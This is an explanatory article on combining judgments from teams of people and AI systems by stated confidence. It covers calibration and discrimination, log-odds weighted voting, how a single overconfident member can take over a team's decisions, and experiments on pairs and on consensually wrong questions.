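# Weighting judgments by stated confidence in teams of people and AI systems, and what happens when the confidence misleads

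## Confidence and the ways of combining judgments

When several people or AI systems answer the same question, their answers often differ, and someone has to combine them into one. A common method is confidence weighting, which gives more say to the more confident members of the team. People do this informally when they defer to the colleague in a meeting who sounds surest, and engineers build it into software that pools the outputs of several AI models.

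Suppose a patient is short of breath and has either pneumonia or a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung). A doctor diagnoses pneumonia with 60% confidence. An AI system working from the same notes diagnoses pulmonary embolism with 95% confidence. The AI's diagnosis is the better choice if about 95% of the answers it gives with that confidence are correct, but the doctor's is better if only half of them are. The team can't tell which is true from the two confidence levels alone.

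### Calibration and discrimination

Throughout, confidence means the stated or measured probability that a member, whether a person or an AI system, gives to its own answer being correct. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and success rate. *Making better decisions in groups* (Bang and Frith, 2017) gives the example of a calibrated person who gives a set of answers at 70% confidence and gets 70% of them right. Let c be the confidence, and let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Calibration then requires Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every value p that the member uses.

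Overconfidence is confidence above the actual success rate, whatever the cause. Bang and Frith describe a "hard-easy effect", in which people are often overconfident on hard problems and underconfident on easy ones.

Calibration alone doesn't show which answers to trust. Somebody who says 70% on every question and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but gives the right and wrong answers the same confidence. This person lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates a member's right answers from its wrong ones. (Psychologists also call it metacognitive sensitivity, and forecasters call it resolution.) The usual measure is the area under a curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The person who always says 70% scores 0.5, the same as chance, and perfect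 separation scores 1. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions for GPT-3.5, now a very old language model.

A member can also discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated, for example by saying 99% on every right answer and 90% on every wrong one. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) notes that poor calibration leads a user to misread the confidence score, while a score with zero discrimination carries no information.

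Poor calibration is also often easier to fix than poor discrimination. Given a record of past answers, an analyst can learn that "90%" from this member means "wrong" and relabel the number. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, note that such corrections often repair calibration, whereas better discrimination typically requires changes to the model or its training. Relabelling changes what a number means, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones given with the same number.

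A less accurate adviser can make a better team than a more accurate one if its confidence has better discrimination. For example, a person who has a 70% chance of being right on any question might consult one of two AI systems, both calibrated. System A is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence. The person does best by always copying A, which gives 80% accuracy. System B is right only 65% of the time, but it reports 95% confidence in half its answers and 35% in the other half. (A best answer can have only a 35% chance of being right when there are more than two options.) The person takes B's answer in the first half, ignores it in the second, and is right on 82.5% of the questions overall. Li and Steyvers call this an inversion scenario and derive the general conditions for it. They also found it in an experiment with human participants.

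A model's accuracy does not reliably indicate its calibration either. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 medical exam questions in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration, with an average gap of about 9 percentage points between its confidence and its success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked third in accuracy and had the smallest gap, 6 points.

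### Four rules and one patient

Now add a second doctor, who says pneumonia at 90%. There are four basic ways to combine the three answers.

A majority vote takes the answer that most members give and ignores confidence. Averaging probabilities converts each answer into a probability for the same diagnosis, then takes the mean. The AI gives embolism 95%, the first doctor's answer implies 40% and the second's implies 10%, so the mean is 48.3%. A confidence-weighted vote gives more confident votes more weight and picks the answer with the largest total. The standard weight for a vote with confidence c is the log-odds, ln(c/(1 − c)), which is optimal when votes are independent and calibrated. The most-confident rule, which psychologists call "maximum-confidence slating", takes the answer of whichever member is most confident on that question.

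| Rule | For pneumonia | For embolism | Team's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 2 votes | 1 vote | Pneumonia |
| Averaging probabilities | 51.7% | 48.3% | Pneumonia |
| Confidence-weighted vote (log-odds) | 2.60 | 2.94 | Embolism |
| Most-confident rule | 90% | 95% | Embolism |

So the rules split two against two on the same inputs. Averaging and log-odds disagree because they treat the gap between 90% and 95% differently. Averaging treats it as five percentage points, while log-odds uses odds of 9 to 1 and 19 to 1, so the AI's vote multiplies the odds by more than twice as much as the second doctor's does.

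The weighted vote and the most-confident rule can also give different answers. If the second doctor had said 94%, the log-odds total for pneumonia would have been 3.16 and the weighted vote would have switched to pneumonia, while the most-confident rule would have stayed with the AI. The two rules can differ only when there are at least three members. Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021) point out in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* that with only two members, the weighted vote always goes to the more confident one, so the original disagreement between one doctor and one AI can't distinguish the two rules.

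If the team used raw confidence instead of log-odds as weights, pneumonia would win by 1.50 to 0.95. With three members and two options, raw-confidence weights can never overturn a majority, because one vote weighs at most 1 and the other two weigh at least 0.5 each.

Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, compared some of these rules using two existing sets of diagnoses by general practitioners, one from written cases (260 doctors) and one from consultations with actors playing patients (30 doctors). They simulated groups of three to nine doctors. Choosing the most common diagnosis clearly beat the average single doctor, and more so in larger groups. The most-confident rule gained little on the written cases and nothing with the actors. Discrimination explains this difference, because more confident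 doctors were somewhat more often right on the written cases, while confidence had no detectable relation to accuracy with the actors.

### Independent errors and complementarity

Counting votes equally can be a good way to combine judgments, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. If each member of a group is right with the same probability above one half, and their errors are independent, the majority is more reliable than any single member and becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each member is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three members and 92% with eleven.

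Independence is the hard condition to meet, because it takes more than members keeping their votes secret from one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* entry explains that shared evidence, training and circumstances push votes in the same direction even among people who never speak. Meyen and colleagues give the example of several radiologists reading the same X-ray. If the X-ray is misleading, it misleads all of them, and in the worst case their combined opinions hold no more information than one.

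The statistical case for mixing people with AI systems is that they may make different kinds of mistakes. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, pooled physicians' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with those of five language models (all since superseded). They weighted people and models by past accuracy. The mixed groups did better than individual physicians, single models, or groups made up of only physicians or only models. Individual models missed the correct diagnosis altogether in 34% to 54% of cases, and in roughly a third of those an individual physician had listed it.

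A human-AI team achieves complementarity when it is more accurate than both the human alone and the AI alone. A team can improve on the human without achieving this. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial with 70 clinicians, those who compared their own assessment with an AI system's scored 85% or 82%, depending on which assessment came first, while clinicians with their usual resources scored 75%. The AI alone scored 90%. Its lead over the teams wasn't statistically significant, but the trial gives no sign that the teams outperformed the AI.

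Even when people know things that the AI gets wrong, the team has to identify those questions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used confidence to choose between the human's and the AI's answers, and scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. The AI was wrong and the human side right on only 8.9% of the items, which left little room for gains. The AI's confidence was also distributed in much the same way for its right and wrong answers. They had recalibrated the confidence scores beforehand, but recalibration doesn't make confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

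### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A doctor who says 60% is reporting how certain they feel, whereas a language model's "95%" can stand for quite different quantities.

A model's confidence may be a number that it outputs. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which contains the question, the model's own full answer, and a request to rate its confidence in that answer from 0 to 100. This method works with any system that returns text.

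A language model's confidence may come from the probabilities it assigns to each candidate for the next token (a word or part of a word) as it produces text. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" can serve as the confidence in option B. For free-text answers, researchers use a method called P(True), in which they show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and take the probability of "true" as the confidence. The team needs access to these probabilities, which not every provider gives.

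A model's confidence can also be measured by how often its repeated answers agree. If the model answers the same question twenty times, with some randomness in the output, and nineteen answers match, its confidence is 95%. Free-text answers first have to be grouped by meaning, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer.

It is unclear which of these measures best separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Steyvers and Peters, reviewing research to early 2025, favored token probabilities over stated numbers. Newer results are mixed. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two model families on 100 trivia questions and found AUCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for stated confidence, but only 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared all three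 measures on 50 graduate-level science questions and found no clear winner. Both comparisons are small, and the ranking may well depend on the model and the task.

Agreement has a weakness that is easier to identify. Repeated answers from one model, like the radiologists' readings of a single X-ray, can all share the same error, because a misconception in the model can turn up in every sample. In Meyer and colleagues' data, all the samples agreed on the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. In Ding's main audit of 265,000 samples, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases on the science questions, and the shared answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. A doctor's judgment with a well-calibrated confidence of 60% would be more reliable than such an answer.

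Stated numbers have a different problem in that they change with the wording of the request. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request without changing its meaning or the answers being rated, the scores shifted by 4 to 8 points on average, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed an 80% cut-off. If a team's rule uses a threshold, a shift like this can change the team's decision.

### Formulas, readers and discussions

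A confidence number's effect on the team's answer also depends on where the number is used. In a formula, such as the four rules above, the rule fixes how much it counts. An inflated 95% gets the same weight as a justified 95%, but it doesn't change the other members' votes.

A person who reads an AI's advice before deciding can weight it very differently from any formula. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments; in some of them, the AI's advice came with a confidence or probability. When the AI contradicted people and was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. The paper compared this with a procedure in which one person judges without seeing the AI's answer and, if the two disagree, a second person who also hasn't seen it breaks the tie. That second person sided with a correct AI 71% of the time.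 The tie-breaking procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. However, it was worse at rejecting wrong answers from the AI. Tie-breakers voted against them only 47% of the time, while people who read wrong advice that contradicted them rejected it 80% of the time. The procedure was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

In a discussion, members can change both their answers and their confidence after hearing the others. Meyen and colleagues had seven groups of three students judge whether a coin was fair or biased. Each student watched a different sequence of colored disks generated by the same coin, gave an answer and a confidence, and then discussed it with the other two. The groups' decisions were about as accurate as a confidence-weighted vote on the students' initial answers, and more accurate than a majority vote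 on them. The students weighted one another somewhat more equally than the weighted vote would, and ended up less confident. The setting was favorable because the evidence was independent by design and earlier work had found people well calibrated on this task.

Discussion also lets members check the reasons behind a confidence rating. Bang and Frith report that a well-argued opinion generally sways people more than one stated with high confidence. Without that check, confidence can spread without the reasons for it. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) describe how an AI agent that accepts another agent's confident claim also takes on the uncertainty behind it, often with no record of where it came from.

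## The optimal weights and the damage done by unequal overconfidence

The log-odds weight follows from how independent evidence combines. A confidence of c means the odds that an answer is right are c/(1 − c), so 75% means 3 to 1 and 90% means 9 to 1. If two calibrated members make independent errors and both give the same answer at 75%, their odds multiply to 9 to 1, and the answer has a 90% chance of being right. If they give opposite answers at 75%, the odds cancel and the team knows no more than before.

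### Why the odds multiply

Ito and Sasaki (2023), in *Casting votes of antecedents play a key role in successful sequential decision-making*, give a short derivation for questions with two options. Suppose three students have to decide whether a suspect is guilty, and each has their own probability p of being right. If the suspect is innocent, the "innocent" votes are right and the "guilty" votes are wrong. Since the errors are independent, the probability of that pattern of votes is the product of p for each "innocent" vote and 1 − p for each "guilty" vote. If the suspect is guilty, p and 1 − p change places. Dividing the first probability by the second leaves a factor of p/(1 − p) for each "innocent" vote and (1 − p)/p for each "guilty" vote. If guilt and innocence were equally likely before anyone voted, the product of these factors is the odds that the suspect is innocent.

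Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Each "innocent" vote adds ln(p/(1 − p)), each "guilty" vote subtracts it, and the team chooses "innocent" if the total is above zero. That answer is always the more probable one given the votes, so no other way of counting the same votes can be right more often.

Meyen and colleagues give an example in which one student votes "innocent" with 76% confidence and two vote "guilty" with 51% each. A majority vote would produce a guilty verdict, but the log-odds weights are 1.15 for the confident student and 0.04 for each of the others, which leaves a total of 1.07 in favor of innocence. A total T corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−T)), here about 75%, only slightly below the confident student's 76%.

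Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush brought the result into economics with *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, report that Shapley had proved it separately and that the same mathematics already existed in pattern recognition and automata theory. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, call it a corollary of Bayes' theorem. They found it counterintuitive that a member's weight depends only on that member's own accuracy, whoever else is in the group.

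A member's influence depends on the other members' weights. Shapley and Grofman give the example of three members who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, which makes their weights 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85. The best member outweighs the other two together, so the group should follow that member. Doing so makes the group right 70% of the time, compared with 67% under majority vote. If the weakest member improves to 65%, their weight rises to 0.62. The two less accurate members can then outvote the best one, and majority vote becomes the optimal rule, with 72% accuracy.

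Weak members can help even when strong ones are present. In another of Shapley and Grofman's groups, two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. The best rule follows the two strong members when they agree and lets the other three break the tie when they don't. This rule is right 92.7% of the time, compared with 90% for one strong member alone and 87.7% for a majority vote.

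Many other sets of weights would produce the same decisions in these groups, because the decisions depend only on which combinations of members can outvote which others. So a moderate error in the weights often does no harm, though it does when it lets someone win a vote they should lose.

### What the formula takes for granted

The derivation assumes that errors are independent and that the two answers are equally likely at the start. Suppose that pneumonia is four times as common as the alternative among patients like this one, and that two doctors have learned nothing useful from the examination. Both sensibly report 80% for pneumonia. Multiplying their odds counts the base rate twice and gives 16 to 1, or 94%, although the team has no other evidence.

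The most important condition here is that the numbers used to set the weights are accurate. Nitzan and Paroush assumed that everyone's accuracy was known, and *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) points out that their result doesn't cover estimated accuracies. A confidence-weighted vote replaces the known accuracy with each member's stated confidence on each question. This can be an improvement if members are reliably more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. If the stated confidence is accurate and the members' errors are independent, the team's resulting confidence is accurate too. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) notes that the ideal Bayesian vote is perfectly calibrated.

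### How closely real groups follow it

In the coin experiment by Meyen and colleagues, each student saw 11 to 13 red and blue disks at five per second, too fast for calculation. A fair coin produced red 50% of the time, and a biased coin 60%. Each of the seven groups judged twelve sets of sequences built from four scenarios. In two scenarios, the most confident student should overrule the other two, so the formula and a majority vote give different answers. One of these scenarios has the same numbers as the suspect example, 76% against 51% and 51%.

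In 76.2% of trials, the groups' answer after discussion was the one that all the disks together best supported. The formula reached that answer equally often when applied to the votes and confidence that students had recorded before talking. A majority vote reached it in 66.7% of trials. Seven groups is a small sample, and their lead over majority vote was statistically significant in only one of the researchers' two tests (p = 0.084 and p = 0.016).

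The researchers measured how far the groups evened out the weights by fitting an exponent to them, where 1 reproduces the formula and 0 gives everyone an equal vote. The groups averaged 0.67. In the researchers' scenario, one student is 81% confident that a coin is fair, and two others are 58% and 72% confident that it is biased. The formula's weights favor the first student by 1.45 to 1.27, but with an exponent of 0.67 they favor the other two by 1.43 to 1.28. The evidence that groups even out the weights is not strong, because a model with the exponent fixed at 1 fitted about as well by one of the researchers' two criteria.

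The groups were more clearly underconfident. If three students agree on an answer with individual confidences of 87%, 70% and 62%, together they should be 96% sure, but a group with the average fitted values would report about 83%.

### When everyone is equally overconfident

If every member's log-odds are wrong by the same factor, the team still makes the same choice. For example, if they are all twice what they should be, the total is also doubled, but it stays on the same side of zero. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) states more generally that scaling all the weights in a weighted vote by a constant leaves the rule unchanged.

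The team's combined confidence comes out too high. Suppose two members make independent errors, and each states 90% confidence on every question but is right on only 70% of them. When they agree, the formula multiplies their stated odds of 9 to 1 and gives 81 to 1, or a probability of 98.8%. The true odds are 7/3 times 7/3, or about 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 84.5%. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the same 84.5% for an 8–6 split among fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time, because only the margin matters when accuracies are equal, and the margin is two in both cases.

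This matters if the team acts on the number. A hospital that skips a confirming scan whenever its team is over 95% sure would skip it here, and the team would be wrong in about one case in six. If the team has a record of past answers, it can divide the log-odds by 2.6, which turns each member's 90% back into 70% and the team's 98.8% into 84.5%.

In this argument, though, members are equally overconfident only if overconfidence multiplies all their weights by the same factor. Adding ten percentage points to everyone's confidence doesn't do this, because it triples the weight of a member who should say 55% but multiplies the weight of one who should say 85% by only 1.7.

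In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026), a council of language models was overconfident, and the models' stated confidence was little help in choosing among their answers. The models stated about 83% confidence on average and were right about 73% of the time. Weighting their votes by stated confidence gave 73.2% accuracy, no better than the 73.4% from taking the most common answer. The best single model scored 74.4%.

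### When one member is more overconfident than the rest

Suppose that A, B and C answer two-option questions and make independent errors, and that A is right 70% of the time and B and C are each right 75% of the time. Their correct weights are 0.85, 1.10 and 1.10. Any two members outweigh the third, so the optimal rule is a plain majority vote, which is right 82.5% of the time.

B and C are calibrated and always say 75%. A always says 95%, which carries a weight of 2.94. B's and C's weights add up to only 2.20, so A decides every question and the team's accuracy drops to 70%, below the 75% that B would achieve alone.

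| A's stated confidence | A's weight | B and C's combined weight | Who decides | Team's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% (correct) | 0.85 | 2.20 | Majority | 82.5% |
| 89% | 2.09 | 2.20 | Majority | 82.5% |
| 91% | 2.31 | 2.20 | A | 70% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.20 | A | 70% |

The damage is all or nothing. A can claim anything up to 90% without changing a single decision, because B and C together have odds of 3 times 3, or 9 to 1, which is exactly 90%. Just above that, A takes over completely. (If A overstated its confidence on only half the questions, chosen at random, the team would lose half as much.)

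All of the loss comes from the 21% of questions on which B and C agree with each other but not with A. The team sides with A on these questions and reports 68% confidence, but A is right on only about 21% of them. On the other 79% of questions, at least one of B and C agrees with A, and the team gives the same answer as a majority vote would.

The damage doesn't depend on how overconfident the team is as a whole. If B and C were as overconfident as A, with their log-odds stretched by the same factor, they would each say about 98%. Everybody's confidence would then be far too high, but the team's accuracy would return to 82.5%. B and C would need to say only a little over 81% to have the same effect. Underconfidence can also cause the damage. If A honestly says 70% but B and C are too modest and say 60%, their odds multiply to only 2.25 to 1, while A's are 2.33 to 1, so A decides every answer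 without having exaggerated.

A larger group reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With four members at 75% instead of two, A at 95% can no longer overrule all of them. But A and one ally can still outvote the other three, and the team is right 79% of the time, compared with 89% under majority vote. Grofman and colleagues, citing then-unpublished work, add that in large groups even the optimal weights don't seem to improve much on a majority vote. If so, asking members of a large group for their confidence risks a large loss of accuracy for little potential gain.

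The leveling that Meyen and colleagues saw in real groups can protect a group from its most overconfident member, though it reduces accuracy somewhat when confidence is accurate. With an exponent of 0.67, A's weight is 2.06 and the combined weight of B and C is 2.13, so the majority still narrowly outweighs A.

Grofman and colleagues also describe a way to set weights without using what members say about themselves or knowing the right answers. Each member's weight is the proportion of questions on which they agree with the group's majority, minus one half. In the example, A agrees with the majority on 79% of questions and B and C on 81%, so their weights are 0.29, 0.31 and 0.31. These weights again produce the same decisions as majority vote. But the method relies on independent errors, since members who share a mistake also agree with one another.

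### Pairs of unequal ability

A's overconfidence was assumed, but something similar can arise without anyone exaggerating, as in a task studied by Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) in *Optimally interacting minds*. Two people saw six striped patches for 85 milliseconds and then six more. One patch in one of the two sets had slightly higher contrast, and each person privately chose the set they thought contained it. If they disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer. The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, s, by how sharply their choices shifted as the difference in contrast grew.

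The model that fitted best, "weighted confidence sharing", works as follows. Each person gets a noisy impression of the contrast difference. Their confidence depends on the size of the impression divided by the typical size of their own noise, and the pair goes with whoever has the larger ratio. This amounts to adding the two ratios, with their signs, and seeing which answer the sum favors. The two sensitivities add up, but so does the noise, which grows by a factor of √2. The pair's sensitivity is therefore

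s(pair) = (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

Two equally sensitive people are 41% more sensitive as a pair than either is alone. A pair is more sensitive than its better member only if the weaker member has more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the better one's sensitivity. If the weaker member is half as sensitive as the better one, the pair is 6% more sensitive than the better one alone. If the weaker member is one fifth as sensitive, the pair is 15% less sensitive than the better one alone.

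Unequal overconfidence can explain the loss. A member who sees only noise will still have some large impressions by chance. If that member reads each ratio as a probability from the normal curve, their confidence will average 75%, although only half their answers are right. A sharp-sighted partner who reads the ratios the same way isn't overconfident, so the pair follows the weaker member too often.

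Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, use the example of two cricket umpires to explain what information is lost. The umpires disagree about whether the bowler's foot crossed the line, and each conveys only the ratio of what he saw to the noise in his vision. A listener can't tell whether a high ratio comes from a strong impression or good eyesight. If the umpires could share the impression and its reliability separately, their joint sensitivity would be √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are their individual sensitivities. This is at least as high as the better umpire's sensitivity.

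The experiments supported the pessimistic model. Fifteen pairs with similar sensitivities beat their better members. The researchers then tested eleven pairs while secretly adding visual noise to one member's display, to both or to neither, at random from trial to trial. Pairs gained when the noise was equal, but showed no reliable gain when it was unequal. In most cases below the 41% threshold, the pair did worse than its better member. The pair's relative performance rose with the similarity of its members, along a line with a slope of 0.60 and an intercept of 0.74, close to the 0.71 that the model predicts for both.

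This was a hard test for the pairs. They didn't know about the noise and couldn't learn whose judgment to discount, because the noise kept switching between members. A team might do better if its weak member is always the same person.

Further experiments separated the effect of talking from the effect of feedback. Fourteen pairs who got feedback after every trial, but could share their choices and not their confidence, did no better than their better member. Eleven pairs who could talk but never found out whether they were right did outperform their better member.

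The model also assumes that both members judge their own certainty well, and equally well. Pescetelli, Rees and Bahrami (2016), in *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition*, consider this too optimistic. They had 16 pairs bet money on their answers, and kept adjusting the difficulty so that every participant was right about 71% of the time. This largely removed differences in accuracy from the comparison. Pairs whose members had better discrimination on average made better joint decisions and had a larger advantage over the average individual.

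### Can a rule replace the discussion?

If a pair should follow its more confident member, it may be able to skip discussion and just compare confidence ratings. The psychologist Asher Koriat had found that this rule beats the better member in pairs he had matched for accuracy. *Does interaction matter?* (Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues, 2014) tested it on 29 unmatched pairs of male friends doing the same kind of visual task. Each man privately gave an answer and rated his confidence from 1 to 5. When the two disagreed, the computer picked one to decide for both. He could see his partner's rating and, in about half the pairs, also discuss it. Discussion made no significant difference, so the researchers combined the two versions.

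The most-confident rule beat the better member only in pairs where the weaker member had more than about 60% of the better one's sensitivity, a higher threshold than the model's 41%. A likely reason is that the men's confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right, with an average association of 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Above roughly 80% similarity, the rule did as well as the pairs' own decisions. Below that, the pairs did better, apparently because they took account of whose confidence deserved trust. The member with better discrimination got his way more often, and this explained about 30% of the variation between pairs in whose answer prevailed. The men were told the right answer after each trial, so they could learn whose high ratings were informative, which a fixed rule that uses only the current ratings cannot do.

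Bang and colleagues also tested a common fix, rescaling everyone's confidence to the same average and spread before comparing it. This removes the advantage of a person who rates everything highly. It helped the rule slightly when members were similar but hurt it slightly when they were not, since the better member's higher average confidence could be deserved.

The team of A, B and C has the same dilemma if it has no record of A's answers. If A really is right 95% of the time, ignoring the 95% and taking a majority vote lowers the team's accuracy by about 3 percentage points, to 91.9%. If A is right only 70% of the time, following A makes the team 12.5 points less accurate than a majority vote would. So the team should follow A only if it thinks there is more than an 80% chance that the 95% is genuine. At exactly 80%, A's expected accuracy is 90%, the level above which A's vote should outweigh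 the other two combined.

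## When confidence follows popular opinion instead of truth

Whether to trust a confident answer can depend on the question as well as the person. *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) gives the example of two people who disagree about a capital city. The more confident person is probably right if they are choosing between Oslo and Copenhagen for Norway, but probably wrong if they are choosing between Canberra and Sydney for Australia.

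The Australian question is consensually wrong, meaning that most respondents get it wrong. Earlier research had found that people are usually more confident when they are right, but in those studies the right answer was usually also the popular one. Koriat separated correctness from popularity by including many questions that most people get wrong. On these questions, people were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. In studies of word meanings, general knowledge, memory and vision, confidence rose with the proportion of other people who gave the same answer, even though nobody knew what the others had said.

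### How a shared pool of considerations produces confidence

Koriat explains this with the self-consistency model. Someone asked to name Australia's capital recalls a few things, perhaps that Sydney is famous, that it has hosted the Olympics, or that the parliament meets in Canberra. They pick the answer that most of these considerations favor, and feel more confident the more the considerations agree. The crucial assumption is that people with similar experience draw their considerations from the same pool.

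Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022), in *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, write out the mathematics for questions with two options. A person draws an odd number n of considerations, and each independently favors the right answer with probability p. The person is right if at least (n + 1)/2 of them do, which has the probability

P = Σ C(n, h) pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, summed from h = (n + 1)/2 to n.

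If a share q of the sampled considerations favors the chosen answer, the person's confidence is 1 − √(q(1 − q)). This is 1 when all the considerations agree and close to 0.5 when they are almost evenly split.

Suppose everyone draws five considerations and 70% of the pool favors one answer. Then 84% of people choose that answer. Of these people, 20% draw five considerations that all agree, compared with only 1.5% of the people who choose the other answer. By the formula, people who give the common answer are 65% confident on average, and those who give the uncommon one are 53% confident.

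Whether the common answer is right or wrong, 84% of people give it, and they are the more confident group. A pair that follows its more confident member, and tosses a coin when confidence is tied, gives the common answer 90% of the time. Following confidence therefore raises accuracy from 84% to 90% when the common answer is right and lowers it from 16% to 10% when it is wrong.

Litvinova and colleagues acknowledge that real considerations are not equally informative or fully independent. But they argue that the same pattern follows from any model in which clearer evidence makes people more likely to choose an answer and more confident in it.

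### Koriat's virtual pairs

Koriat tested the most-confident rule on pairs of students who never worked together. In the first study, students did the striped-patch task that Bahrami and colleagues had used and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Koriat rescaled the ratings so that every student's ratings had the same average and spread, then matched students of similar accuracy into 19 pairs. The rule was right 69.88% of the time, compared with 67.82% for the better member, and it beat the better member in 18 of the 19 pairs. Adding a third student to each pair raised the rule's accuracy to 71.88%.

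In a second study, participants judged which of two European countries had the larger area or population. Koriat paired the countries at random, so the questions were a fair sample of the subject and weren't chosen to mislead. The rule again outperformed the better member.

He then used two sets of 40 questions that included many misleading ones. In one set, students judged which of two irregular lines was longer, and in the other, which of two shapes had the larger area. A majority chose the wrong answer on 8 of the line questions and 16 of the shape questions. A further study used general-knowledge questions, including 35 that a clear majority answered correctly and 13 that a clear majority answered incorrectly.

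| Questions | Better member | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Striped patches | 67.82% | 69.88% | 64.93% |
| Area of countries | 78.44% | 81.44% | 74.93% |
| Population of countries | 79.67% | 81.96% | 77.11% |
| Lines and shapes, majority right | 82.48% | 85.87% | 79.25% |
| Lines and shapes, majority wrong | 26.60% | 19.87% | 31.89% |
| General knowledge, majority right | 80.57% | 85.57% | 74.71% |
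| General knowledge, majority wrong | 23.08% | 19.23% | 26.53% |

Scores on the consensually wrong questions are low by definition, but that doesn't explain why the more confident answers did worst. On 21 of the line and shape questions that most students got wrong, the students who were wrong were more confident on average than those who were right, while the opposite was true on only 3.

Taking the less confident answer worked best on these questions, but at 31.89% it was much worse than tossing a coin. It would also be the wrong policy for every other kind of question, so a team could use it only if it knew which questions were misleading.

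On the lines and shapes, the most-confident rule gained 3.39 percentage points over the better member when the majority was right and lost 6.73 points when the majority was wrong. If w is the proportion of consensually wrong questions, the gains and losses cancel when 3.39(1 − w) = 6.73w, which gives w = 33.5%. At these rates, the rule does worse than the better member on average once more than about a third of the questions are consensually wrong.

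That threshold is specific to this experiment. The same calculation gives 30% for the lines alone, 37% for the shapes alone and 56% for the general-knowledge questions, where the rule's loss was small and not statistically significant. Whether the rule helped overall depended on the mix of questions. It gained about 1.2 points over the better member on the line questions, 20% of which were consensually wrong, but lost about a quarter of a point on the shape questions, 40% of which were consensually wrong.

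The model also predicts this pattern when one person answers twice, because that person draws from the same pool both times. Koriat had 50 students judge the lines and shapes again after a week and took the more confident of each student's two answers. Where the majority was right, the chosen answers were correct 82.54% of the time, compared with an average of 81.24% for the two sessions. Where the majority was wrong, they were correct 24.06% of the time, compared with 25.00%, a difference that could easily be chance. The gains were smaller than with two people because a student's two answers were much more alike (a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.02 between the members of a pair).

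### Discussion can make a shared error worse

Two people who discuss a question might notice that it is misleading. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested this in two experiments, each with 40 pairs of students. One used the irregular lines, and the other used geographical statements such as "Lima, Peru is west of Miami, Florida". Lima is east of Miami, but people tend to picture South America directly below North America and accept the statement.

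In the geography experiment, students first judged all the statements alone, then discussed each one with a partner and agreed on an answer, and finally judged them alone again.

| Geographical statements | Alone | Together | Alone again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority right | 79.46% | 88.75% | 83.04% |
| Majority wrong | 34.11% | 21.07% | 25.71% |

Discussion made the students more confident on both kinds of statement. When a pair agreed on a wrong answer to a consensually wrong statement, its members' average confidence rose from 80% before the discussion to 84% after it. Part of the effect lasted when the students went back to working alone, as they were still less accurate and more confident on these statements. The line experiment gave similar results. Across all questions, discussion did not significantly change accuracy in either experiment.

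Deference to the more confident partner explains only part of the effect of discussion. When partners disagreed, the more confident one prevailed 58% of the time on the line questions and 65% on the geography questions. Whether it raised or lowered accuracy, discussion also changed it more than always taking the more confident partner's answer would have. Across the two experiments, that rule would have scored 30.76% on the consensually wrong questions, and the pairs did significantly worse.

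Koriat suggests that partners contribute different considerations from the same pool, so when the pool mostly favors the wrong answer, they are more likely to choose it together than alone. But the simple version of the model can't explain the extra loss. If each partner has five considerations, counting all ten gives the same answer as following the more confident partner, because the answer favored by the larger margin wins either way. The extra loss may have occurred because the students' ratings reflected their considerations only roughly, or because talking brought new ones to mind.

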